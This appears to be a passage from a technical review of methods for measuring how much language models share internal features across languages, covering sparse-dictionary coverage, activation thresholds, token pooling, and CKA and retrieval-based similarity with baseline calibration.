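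Features missing from the dictionary could raise or lower the measured overlap. Suppose a model uses 10 shared features for the English and Serbian versions of a text, plus 10 specific to each language, so the true overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. If the dictionary lacks 6 of the Serbian-specific features, the measured overlap rises to 10/24, or 0.42. If instead the dictionary represents 4 of the shared concepts with features that respond only to the English version, and has no features for them in Serbian, the measured overlap falls to 6/30, or 0.20. If the 6 Serbian-specific features are missing as well, it is 6/24, or 0.25.

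Harrasse and colleagues argue that fair comparisons between languages require dictionaries trained on balanced text. They trained their CLTs on equal numbers of activity vectors from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They kept this balance even for models trained on text that was up to 90% English, so differences between those models could not come from the language mix in the dictionaries' training text.

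Equal numbers of vectors can still cover languages unequally, because each token gives one vector and some languages need more tokens per word. Harrasse and colleagues found that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though they had also trained it on balanced text, so the Arabic sample probably contained fewer words than the English one. Training the dictionary on balanced data may also give a rare language more space in the dictionary than it has in the model. This helps in finding what two languages share, but makes the features less representative of the model's everyday activity.

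When comparing models, the amount of text each dictionary learned from matters as well as the mixture of languages. The largest dictionary for 18L learned from about 3 billion tokens and Haiku's from about 16 billion. Anthropic hasn't published the language proportions, but if 5% of each had been Chinese, 18L's dictionary would have had 150 million Chinese tokens and Haiku's 800 million. The dictionary for 18L may therefore have had fewer opportunities to learn Chinese features, shared or not, and the two models differed most on the Chinese pairs.

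Training two dictionaries on the same model, one with balanced text and one with mostly English text, would directly measure how the mixture of languages affects the overlap between English and Chinese. If the overlap changed noticeably, comparisons between models would have to use dictionaries trained on the same mixture.

### The activity that a dictionary fails to reproduce

Reconstruction quality varies greatly between public dictionaries. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied how three models settle on an output language while translating. They measured how well ready-made SAEs reproduced the residual stream at the last token of the prompt:

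| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the residual stream | 2,560 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Dictionary size per layer | About 262,000 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Features per entry | About 102 | 16 | 32 |
| Active features | About 100–150 | 50 | 50 |
| Fidelity, depending on the layer | 90–96% | 45–73% | 26–55% |

Llama's dictionary had twice as many features per entry as Qwen's and the same number of active features, but its reconstruction was less accurate. Matching those two settings would not have been enough to make the reconstructions equally accurate.

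Fidelity here is one minus the length of the error divided by the length of the original vector:

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

At a fidelity of 45%, the error is 55% as long as the vector, so its squared length is 0.55², or about 30%, of the vector's squared length. Squared length is closer to the usual measures of error, and the squared error was at most 1% for Gemma, 7–30% for Qwen and 20–55% for Llama.

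These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's normalised errors, which measure how well a CLT predicts MLP outputs. A dictionary can also raise its fidelity score by reproducing whatever is the same on every token. If a vector had a constant part of length 10 and a changing part of length 1 at right angles to it, a dictionary that always returned the constant part would score about 90% without containing any information about the text. Gemma's high fidelity therefore needs support from other evidence.

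Qian and Scherrer took the model's activity on prompts that it translated well and copied it into prompts that it translated badly. This often made the model switch to English. They then removed the features that varied from one sentence to another and kept those active on nearly every prompt of the same kind. In Gemma, at the layer where the switch takes place, 60–91% of the outputs still switched to English, depending on the language pair. When they removed an equal amount of activity using randomly chosen features, the range was 10–79%. The dictionary had separated information about the sentence from information about the output language.

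The same analysis failed in Qwen. When the researchers removed the features that varied between sentences, only 29% of outputs switched to English. This was no better than with random features, and well below the 63% that switched when they copied the complete activity vectors. In Llama, they found no feature exclusive to one language and did not report the test. Qian and Scherrer attribute these results to the dictionaries, because their experiments with complete activity vectors gave similar results in all three models. Reconstruction quality is a plausible reason, but the models and dictionaries differ in too many ways to isolate its effect.

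Gemma's dictionary also missed something important. Copying complete activity vectors made 76–97% of outputs English, but adding or removing the features associated with particular languages made only 0–5% English. Just before the switch, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. At the layer where the switch begins, the top 50 accounted for only 48%, and the top 100 for 54%.

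A dictionary can reproduce nearly all of a model's activity and still represent a language signal poorly. An overlap count would then include too few language-specific features and overstate how much the model shares across languages. To check for this, researchers can measure the reconstruction error on the texts used for the count, separately for each language and layer. If the error is twice as large on Chinese as on English, or larger on Chinese in the small model than in the large one, part of the difference in overlap may come from features missing from one dictionary.

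## Activation thresholds, sparsity and pooling over tokens

After choosing their texts and a dictionary, researchers still have to decide when a feature counts as active and how to combine activity on many tokens into one list of features. Either decision can change the measured overlap between languages, even when the model stays the same.

### Three rules for calling a feature active

On each token, the encoder gives every feature $i$ a score $z_i$. The activation function then turns the score into a strength:

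- **ReLU** keeps every score above zero and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, which training sets separately for each feature.
- **TopK** keeps the $k$ highest scores on the token and sets the rest to zero.

Most researchers count a feature as active if its strength is above zero. In this invented example, that rule gives a different active set under each function:

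| Feature | Score | JumpReLU threshold | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5.0 | 1.0 | Active | Active | Active |
| Animals | 2.1 | 3.0 | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Plural nouns | 0.9 | 0.5 | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Weather | 0.05 | 0.5 | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

Harrasse and colleagues used ReLU, under which any positive score counts, so a tiny score on one of 16 tokens was enough to make a feature active for the whole sequence.

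JumpReLU sets a feature's activation to zero when it is below a threshold, and each feature has its own threshold. In layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, Karne found thresholds from 201 to 5,198, with a median of 339. The median strength of an active feature was 518, about a tenth of the highest threshold. Ameisen and colleagues also used JumpReLU in the dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L.

Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the scores of the other features. Suppose the feature for size has the 128th highest score on an English word. If it has the same score on the French translation, but that word also activates two French-specific features with higher scores, the size feature drops to 130th place. With $k = 128$, it would be counted as missing in French.

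TopK also gives every token the same number of active features, however much information the token carries. A full stop may therefore keep weak features, while a rare technical term may lose some that matter. Bogdanov and Huang applied ReLU after TopK, so a token could have fewer than 128 active features if some of its top 128 scores were negative.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a probable case of this competition in GPT-2 Small. The two most frequently active features responded to a token's position in the text and were active on about 35% and 40% of tokens. TopK was probably keeping them from activating more weakly on other tokens.

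Different studies can use the same collection of dictionaries with different activation rules. Qian and Scherrer describe the Llama dictionaries they used as TopK. Karne used smaller dictionaries from that collection, converted from TopK to JumpReLU with one threshold per layer. The conversion lets the number of active features vary from token to token, so overlaps measured with the two versions would not be directly comparable.

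### How close features are to their thresholds

If many active features barely pass their thresholds, small differences between texts could decide which ones count. Karne checked this in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. The median active feature was 1.67 times as strong as its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. The average text had 22.4 active features, so about 2.6 of them were borderline.

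Karne concludes that the rule selects features with a real response and not noise around the threshold. That seems right for most features, but a few borderline ones can matter when the lists are this short. At the average overlap of 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, about 12.5 of the 22.4 features in each list are shared. Raising every threshold by a tenth would remove about 2.6 features from each list. If none of those were shared, the overlap would rise to 0.46. If all of them were shared, and different ones dropped out in each language, it would fall to 0.23. The real change would probably be much smaller, because the borderline features are likely to include both shared and unshared ones.

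Karne's figures also cover only the features that passed their thresholds. A feature that is active in English but falls 5% short of its threshold in Serbian counts as missing, just like one that does not respond to the Serbian sentence at all. This could make the measured overlap rise with model size. If a larger model responds to Serbian with the same features as a smaller one, only slightly more strongly, more of them will pass. The encoder's scores just below the thresholds would show how often this happens.

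Karne also compared dictionaries of the same size with low and high L0. The high-L0 dictionaries gave larger and noisier active sets, but the order of the four comparisons and the pattern across layers stayed the same. Karne ran this test only on the 27B model and reports the result as a graph. Like the result of the test with a larger dictionary, it supports the order within one model, but not comparisons between models with different dictionaries.

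### Pooling over tokens

If a count includes every feature that is active on at least one token, longer texts will share more features by chance.

Suppose a feature is active on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it stays inactive on all $T$ tokens is $(1-p)^T$, so the probability that it is active somewhere in the text is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

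If the dictionary has $M$ such features, two unrelated texts of the same length have about $Mq^2$ of them in common, and about $M(2q - q^2)$ are active in at least one text. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore about

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | 1 token | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
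| 1% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A feature for commas or the past tense could easily be active on 1% of tokens. It would hardly affect the overlap measured on a single token, but it would be active at least once in about 63% of 100-token texts.

A real feature's activations on different tokens are not independent. A feature for volcanoes may be active twenty times in an article about Iceland and never in the next hundred articles, so the formula overstates how often it appears in two unrelated texts. The formula should work better for grammar and punctuation features, which are spread more evenly.

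The same formula explains why rare features have low overlap scores. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, by which tokens activate each feature. A feature counts as new if its Jaccard overlap with the best match in the other dictionary is below 0.1. In an ordinary SAE, 68% of the features were new compared with another SAE that differed only in its random starting point. This is partly because rare features score low. By the formula, two unrelated features would each have to be active on about 18% of tokens to reach 0.1 by chance. Overlap scores can therefore be much higher or lower depending on how common the features are.

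Researchers can avoid pooling by comparing single tokens. Karne used the last token, which keeps the lists short but misses any content that the model no longer represents at that point. Bogdanov and Huang compared tokens at equal distances from the end of a solution, up to 500 tokens back. Languages need different numbers of tokens for the same step, so the German and Chinese solutions may be at different steps 300 tokens from the end. That would lower the overlap even if both solutions used the same features for each step.

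Karne tested three ways of reducing a sentence to one set of active features in Gemma 3 27B: taking the last token, the mean over all tokens, or the maximum. Only the last token clearly separated the comparisons from their baselines. Mean pooling gave erratic results from layer to layer, and max pooling gave an overlap close to 1.

The max-pooling result probably has a different cause from the inflation in the table, although it looks like an extreme case of it. Feature strengths are never negative, so a feature's mean strength is above zero exactly when its maximum is. If Karne had pooled feature strengths and then counted those above zero, the mean and the maximum would have given the same active set. Karne presumably pooled the residual stream first and then ran the result through the encoder.

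Taking the maximum of each coordinate separately may create a vector unlike the activity on any real token. In many transformers, a few coordinates are very large on the first token, which is often the same marker in every text. These values would dominate the maximum and make the pooled vectors nearly identical. Karne's result is therefore a good reason not to pool the residual stream this way, but it doesn't measure how much the overlap rises when researchers count features active anywhere in a text.

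### Features that are active on most tokens

Sparse dictionaries also contain some features that are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and finds them in both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries.

To test whether these features come from the model or from training the dictionary, Sun and colleagues removed their directions from the model's activity and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no very frequent features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, very frequent ones still appeared. The very frequent features therefore seem to come from the model's activity, and retraining the dictionary is unlikely to get rid of them.

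Many of these features have little to do with a text's subject. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others make the model more likely to produce words beginning with a particular letter, or affect how confident its predictions are. Such features can be active on two unrelated texts. Position features are a particular problem for last-token comparisons, because the last tokens of two sentences of similar length are at similar positions.

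Frequent features often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, one for each end of a scale. Usually only one of the two is active on a given token, so single tokens from unrelated texts may or may not match. Over a whole paragraph, both are likely to be active at some point, so the pair adds two matches to almost every comparison.

Very frequent features matter most when the lists are as short as Karne's. In a paragraph with 2,000 active features, a handful of very frequent ones would hardly matter. Features active on 1% of tokens would matter more, because there are probably many more of them.

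Some frequent features lower the overlap between languages. In the models that Harrasse and colleagues studied, most high-frequency features were specific to one language, and a few were active on 50–100% of the tokens in that language. The language-specific features in the last layers help determine the output language. Models trained mostly on English had fewer of these features for English than for other languages. An English text and its Chinese translation each activate the features specific to their own language, which lowers the overlap between translations as well as between unrelated texts.

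### Counting features active anywhere in a paragraph

Anthropic pooled over whole paragraphs when it compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with 18L. In the largest dictionary for each model, the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000. If all features were equally common, two unrelated paragraphs of 200 tokens would have an overlap of about 0.001 in either model. Any substantial baseline must therefore come from common features, as in Karne's data.

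An invented example shows how a higher L0, like Haiku's, could look like more sharing if the additional activity comes from common features. Both models in the example share 40% of the features for a paragraph's topic:

| | Lower L0 | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic features active in each language | 100 | 100 |
| Topic features active in both languages | 40 | 40 |
| Features active in every paragraph | 20 | 100 |
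| Overlap between translations | 60/180 = 0.33 | 140/260 = 0.54 |
| Overlap between unrelated paragraphs | 20/220 = 0.09 | 100/300 = 0.33 |

The overlap between translations is much higher in the second model, although both models share the same fraction of their topic features, 0.40. Subtracting the baseline gives 0.24 for the first model and 0.21 for the second, so the first now scores higher. Converting the overlaps to shared fractions and then correcting for the baseline gives the correct 0.40 for both. A baseline can therefore correct for common features, as long as the unrelated paragraphs are about as long as the translations.

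A baseline cannot correct for features that respond to the topic but are weaker in one language. Suppose a feature for volcanoes is active on 5% of the tokens in an English article about Iceland and on 0.5% of those in its French translation. By the pooling formula, the probability that it is active somewhere in 100 tokens is 99% for English and 39% for French. If another dictionary for the same model has a lower threshold for this feature, so that it is active on 2% of the French tokens, the probability for French rises to 87%. The feature is inactive on articles about tennis with both dictionaries, so the baseline stays the same and the increase looks like more sharing.

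If Haiku's dictionary has lower thresholds relative to typical feature strengths than 18L's, that could explain part of the gap between the models. Lower thresholds could also narrow the gap, because they let in weak features that are specific to one language. Anthropic has published the average L0 of each dictionary, but not how many of Haiku's additional active features are shared across languages and how many are specific to one.

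Pooling also hides differences in how often a feature is active. In a 500-token translation, the volcano feature would have a 92% chance of appearing at least once, even if it were active on only 0.5% of tokens. It would then usually be counted as fully shared, although it is active ten times as often in English.

The rule also does not check where in the text a feature is active. A feature for size might respond to a glacier in the first sentence of the English version and to a city in the last sentence of the French one, and it would still count as shared. Pooling over one sentence at a time would remove many of these false matches, because translators usually keep the original sentence divisions.

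### Ways to reduce these effects

Four changes to the count would address different parts of the problem. The last column covers the main comparisons of model sizes by Anthropic, Karne, and Bogdanov and Huang.

| Change | Closest existing use | Used to compare model sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the threshold | Karne, with low- and high-L0 dictionaries for one model | No |
| Weight features by strength | Bogdanov and Huang, with a similarity score calculated from feature strengths | Not in an overlap score |
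| Remove very frequent features | Qian and Scherrer, who separated them from other features but did not measure overlap | No |
| Match the size of the active sets | Bogdanov and Huang, with 128 features per token | Yes, in two Qwen3 models |

Researchers can vary the threshold by recalculating both the overlap and its baseline at, for example, 1, 1.5 and 2 times each feature's original threshold. If the larger model's overlap exceeds its baseline by more than the smaller model's does at every setting, borderline features are unlikely to be the cause. Researchers can also plot the overlap against the number of active features and compare the models where those numbers are equal. They can lower the thresholds too, but this includes scores that the dictionary did not use for reconstruction during training.

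**Weighting by strength** reduces the influence of features that are barely active. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the strengths of feature $i$ on two texts, a weighted Jaccard overlap is

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Suppose a feature for size activates at strength 5 on an English word and 4 on its French translation, and each word also activates one language-specific feature at strength 1. The ordinary overlap is 1/3, or 0.33, and the weighted overlap is 4/7, or 0.57.

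Weighting by strength would count features with high thresholds more than others, because they are always strong when active. Dividing each strength by the feature's threshold or typical strength would help. Very frequent features may also carry much of the total strength. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found that features active on at least 90% of prompts of the same kind supplied 76% of the total strength in layer 16 and 57% in layer 17. They measured this on the last token of a fixed prompt format, so the share is probably lower in ordinary text, but weighting by strength could still raise the baseline.

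Removing very frequent features lowers the baseline, but the right cut-off depends on the length of the text. Excluding features active on more than 10% of tokens might be enough for a single token, but after pooling over 100 tokens, features active on 1% of tokens would still cause considerable overlap by chance. Excluding features that appear in more than a set share of unrelated texts would adjust for length automatically. Researchers should choose that share using texts that are not part of the overlap measurement.

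The drawback is that some frequent features carry information about content. Sun and colleagues found pairs of these features that seem to track the current subject of a text, but the subjects they stand for change from text to text. In one text a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

They tested such pairs by amplifying one feature at a time and asking a language model which of the two the resulting text matched. The model judged 2–5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. If such a feature is active on both a text and its translation, it may represent the same subject in both, but on unrelated texts it probably represents different subjects. An overlap count includes both cases as matches, and removing the feature removes the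 real match along with the false one.

**Matching the size of the active sets** prevents a model from scoring higher just because more of its features are active. Bogdanov and Huang's two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, had nearly the same shared fractions at matching relative depths. Their dictionaries have 8,192 and 10,240 features, so random draws of 128 would share 1.6% and 1.3%, a negligible difference. But TopK does not control how common the active features are, so the two models could still differ in how many of their 128 are active on almost any text.

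Researchers can also match set sizes with JumpReLU dictionaries, for example by keeping only the strongest 500 features in each paragraph. For the Claude comparison, Anthropic would have to do this layer by layer, because the published L0 values are totals for all layers and the two models may have different numbers of active features in each layer. Anthropic could then repeat the count with 250 and 1,000 features to check that the gap between Haiku and 18L does not depend on the cut-off.

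## Similarity measured on raw activations, without a dictionary

Dictionary size, feature splitting and activation thresholds cannot affect a similarity score calculated directly from the model's raw activations. If a larger model shares more features across languages than a smaller one, and its raw activations are also more similar across languages, the dictionaries are unlikely to fully explain the difference. Raw activations also include everything that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

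Researchers mostly compare raw activations using cosine similarity, translation retrieval, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the overlap of active neurons. These measures have their own weaknesses. For example, CKA rises with a model's width even when the activations are random.

### Cosine similarity and translation retrieval

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, here one for a sentence and one for its translation. Researchers get a single vector per sentence by averaging the residual stream over tokens or taking its value at the last token.

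$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Raw values are hard to interpret in language models because activation vectors often share a large component whatever the text. Suppose every sentence vector has a shared component of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a component of length 1 that depends on the meaning. Two sentences with unrelated meanings then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, and perfect translations score 1. A larger model could score higher just because its shared component is larger.

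Translation retrieval avoids this problem by using only the ranking. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, introduced a version that checks whether each sentence is closer to its own translation than to any other sentence. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, write the score for $n$ sentences as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left(S_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{S_{ij},\, S_{ji}\}\right)$$

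where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other. These similarities are invented:

| | French 1 | French 2 | French 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | **0.95** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| English 2 | 0.91 | **0.93** | 0.94 |
| English 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | **0.92** |

The first pair counts as a match because 0.95 is the highest value in its row and column. The other two pairs fail because English 2 is closest to French 3. The MEXA score is 1/3, although every translation has a cosine similarity above 0.9.

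With 300 sentences, random vectors would get a MEXA score of about 1/599, or 0.2%, at any model width. But the score has a ceiling, so two models that retrieve nearly every French translation will both score close to 1, even if one represents the two languages much more similarly than the other does. Sentences on different subjects are also easy to match by topic or by the names they contain.

Kargaran and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between a language's MEXA score and the model's performance on tasks in that language. The score is therefore a good guide to how well a model handles a language, but it could rise with model size because larger models comprehend the language better. Feature overlap could rise for the same reason.

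### Linear CKA

CKA compares how two sets of activations arrange the same items. To compare English and French, a researcher puts the English sentence vectors into a matrix $X$, with one row per sentence, and the vectors of their translations into a matrix $Y$ in the same order. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher calculates the dot product between every pair of English sentences, which gives a table $K = XX^\top$, and does the same for French, which gives $L = YY^\top$. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

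$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert_F\,\lVert L \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is high if, for example, sentences about weather are close together and far from sentences about football in both languages. Subtracting the averages removes the common part that inflates cosine similarity. Rotating all the French vectors together or doubling their lengths leaves CKA unchanged.

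### Why CKA rises with model width

Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random numbers with variance 1, for $n$ sentences and a model of width $d$. A sentence's dot product with itself is then about $d$. Its dot product with any other sentence is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$. When the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, the $n$ entries on the diagonal add up to $nd^2$ and the rest roughly cancel. The squared size of each table is about $nd^2 + n^2d$, so

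$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2 d} = \frac{d}{d + n}$$

The formula in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, gives almost the same result, $d/(d+n+1)$. None of the similarity in this table is real:

| Number of sentences | CKA at width 1,024 | CKA at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
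| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With 300 sentences, a researcher could mistake the difference between 0.77 and 0.93 for evidence that larger models represent languages more similarly.

Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the bias smaller. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, describe this with the participation ratio,

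$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. It equals $d$ when all directions vary equally and 1 when only one varies. Repeating the calculation above with unequal variances gives a chance level of roughly $\gamma/(\gamma+n)$. A model of width 4,096 with a participation ratio of 100 would score about 0.25 on 300 unrelated sentences, not 0.93. The bias therefore favours the larger model only to the extent that its activity also spreads over more directions.

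Width can also inflate CKA when there is real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* for random vectors that share part of their content. If the number of items stays fixed and the width grows, measured CKA approaches 1 however weak the true similarity is.

### Shuffled baselines and the unbiased estimator

A shuffled baseline measures the chance level directly. The researcher keeps the English sentences in order, shuffles the French ones and calculates CKA again. The sentences, the width and the participation ratio all stay the same, so the shuffle removes only the pairing between translations.

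The baseline can account for nearly the whole score. Murphy and colleagues compared layers of two image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Shuffling the recordings barely lowered CKA for one type of brain scan and did not lower it for another. Without this control, the scores would have looked like evidence that the networks and the brain process pictures similarly.

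The unbiased estimator removes the source of the problem, the diagonal of each table. It starts from the tables of dot products before centering, sets their diagonals to zero to give $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and calculates

$$H(\tilde K, \tilde L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

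The first term adds up the products of matching entries. The other two replace the centering step, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Unbiased CKA is $H(\tilde K, \tilde L)$ divided by the square root of $H(\tilde K, \tilde K)\,H(\tilde L, \tilde L)$. It is close to zero for unrelated activations and can be slightly negative. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses this version for its main results to avoid the inflation in plain CKA.

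The correction assumes that the researcher has recorded the whole representation. Chun and colleagues show that it gives scores that are too low when the data cover only a sample of neurons. In one of their examples, two identical representations have 300 equally important dimensions, and their formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1 when 200 neurons are sampled from each. This is rarely a problem for the residual stream of an open model, where researchers can record every coordinate, but it would affect CKA on a few hundred selected neurons.

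### Similarity and scale after calibration

Gröger and colleagues developed a calibration that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the items a few hundred times, take the value $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and use it as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

This calibration has the same form as the baseline correction for feature overlap, but with a stricter zero point. Suppose a smaller model scores 0.80 with $\tau = 0.77$, and a larger one scores 0.94 with $\tau = 0.93$. Their calibrated scores are 0.13 and 0.14, so the larger model's apparent advantage almost disappears.

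The calibration also corrects for depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the highest score after each shuffle and calibrate against those values. Comparisons between languages in a single model usually match each layer only with itself, which involves far fewer pairs, but reporting only the best layer still favours deeper models.

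They applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models come to represent the world in the same way as they become more capable. Using 1,024 pictures with matching text, they compared language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 pairs in all. This table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models:

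| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Agreement on the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For each item, the nearest-neighbour measure finds the 10 closest items in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width. After calibration, this measure still rose with capability, but most of the rise in CKA disappeared. Unbiased CKA still rose before calibration, probably because the researchers reported the best pair of layers, and removing the width bias does not correct for that selection.

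All 204 pairs of language and vision models were more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, but CKA similarity no longer showed a clear increase with capability. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. In a later analysis, *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that neighbour overlap is a much weaker criterion than the full agreement the hypothesis predicts.

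These experiments compared different models, not two languages in one model, so they do not show that similarity between languages stays flat as models grow. But they show that a rise in uncalibrated CKA with model size is weak evidence that similarity is increasing. They also give some support to MEXA, which, like the nearest-neighbour measure, depends on rankings.

### Similarity by layer in a small and a larger model

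Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, used CKA to compare English statements with versions that have only the subject in another language. For example, they replaced "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" with its Arabic name. Their layer-by-layer analysis covered German and Indonesian, which they class as similar to English, and Arabic and Tamil, which they class as dissimilar.

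Similarity was fairly stable across layers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but rose steadily until the middle layer in the 8-billion-parameter model. Dissimilar languages generally had low scores, close to those for a control in which the researchers removed the subject.

Ai and colleagues calculated CKA in batches, which raises the chance level if the batches are small. A batch of 32 random items would score 0.98 at a width of 2,048. Comparing the heights of the two models' curves is therefore unreliable. The shape of each curve is better evidence because all layers of a model have the same width, although the participation ratio can still vary between layers. The rise towards the middle of the 8B model resembles the feature overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But most of each statement stayed in English, so the experiment measures how a model handles a foreign name in an English sentence,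 which is easier than matching full translations.

Ai and colleagues also checked whether the model made the same predictions for both versions. In the smaller model, agreement for the dissimilar languages fell from layer to layer. In the larger model, it recovered from the middle layers onwards, then dropped at the last layer. They suggest that similar activations may be necessary for consistent answers but are not sufficient.

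### Models that have learned only one language

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used CKA on models that cannot share features because they are entirely separate. Each of their main models learned a single language from its own collection of text, with its own vocabulary. The researchers gave parallel sentences to the models for nine languages and compared all 36 pairs of languages. These are the average scores for the last layer on FLORES-200, an earlier release of the FLORES+ sentences:

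| How the vectors were made | Translations | Shuffled | Corrected, $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the sentence | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average giving later tokens more weight | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| One vector per word, matched to its translation | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The last column applies the simple baseline correction, with the shuffled score as $s_0$. Similarity was much lower for words than for sentences, so the choice of how to combine tokens matters for raw activations as well as for features. The shuffled score was also lower for words, probably in part because a text collection contains many more words than sentences.

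Related languages had higher scores, such as 0.82 for English and German compared with 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Raw scores could still be misleading because the chance level differed between pairs. In the middle layer, English scored 0.82 with Swahili and 0.81 with Amharic, but the shuffled scores were 0.24 and 0.41, so English had considerably more similarity above chance with Swahili than with Amharic.

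Similarity rose each time the amount of training text increased, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models had 39 million parameters at the two smaller amounts and 125 million at the two larger ones, so width cannot explain the rises from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes. Five separately developed models, each for a different language and with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, had an average similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.18 when shuffled.

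Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the models use the same directions. Without any adjustment, a sentence's vector in one model was closest to its translation's vector in the other only 0.2% of the time. The researchers next looked for a single rotation $W$ that brings the vectors of one model as close as possible to those of the other:

$$W^\star = \underset{W^\top W = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

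The rotation, fitted on 80% of the sentence pairs, raised retrieval on the rest to 88.7%. CKA stayed at 0.713 because rotation doesn't affect it. The models had arranged the sentences in much the same way but along different directions.

The same rotation also carried facts from one model to another. The researchers took an English model's activity on the name of a country, rotated it and inserted it into a German model as it processed a prompt about a different country's capital. The capital of the inserted country became more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the inserted activity came from the German model and about 50% when it was random.

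### Tokenizers, early layers and shared neurons

Training can change the similarity between languages in models of the same size. Von Rad and colleagues trained 39 models with about 1.1 billion parameters, 16 layers and a width of 2,048. They trained 16 of these on English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries, built from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. When 419 languages share a vocabulary, each gets fewer entries, so the tokenizer splits words into more pieces.

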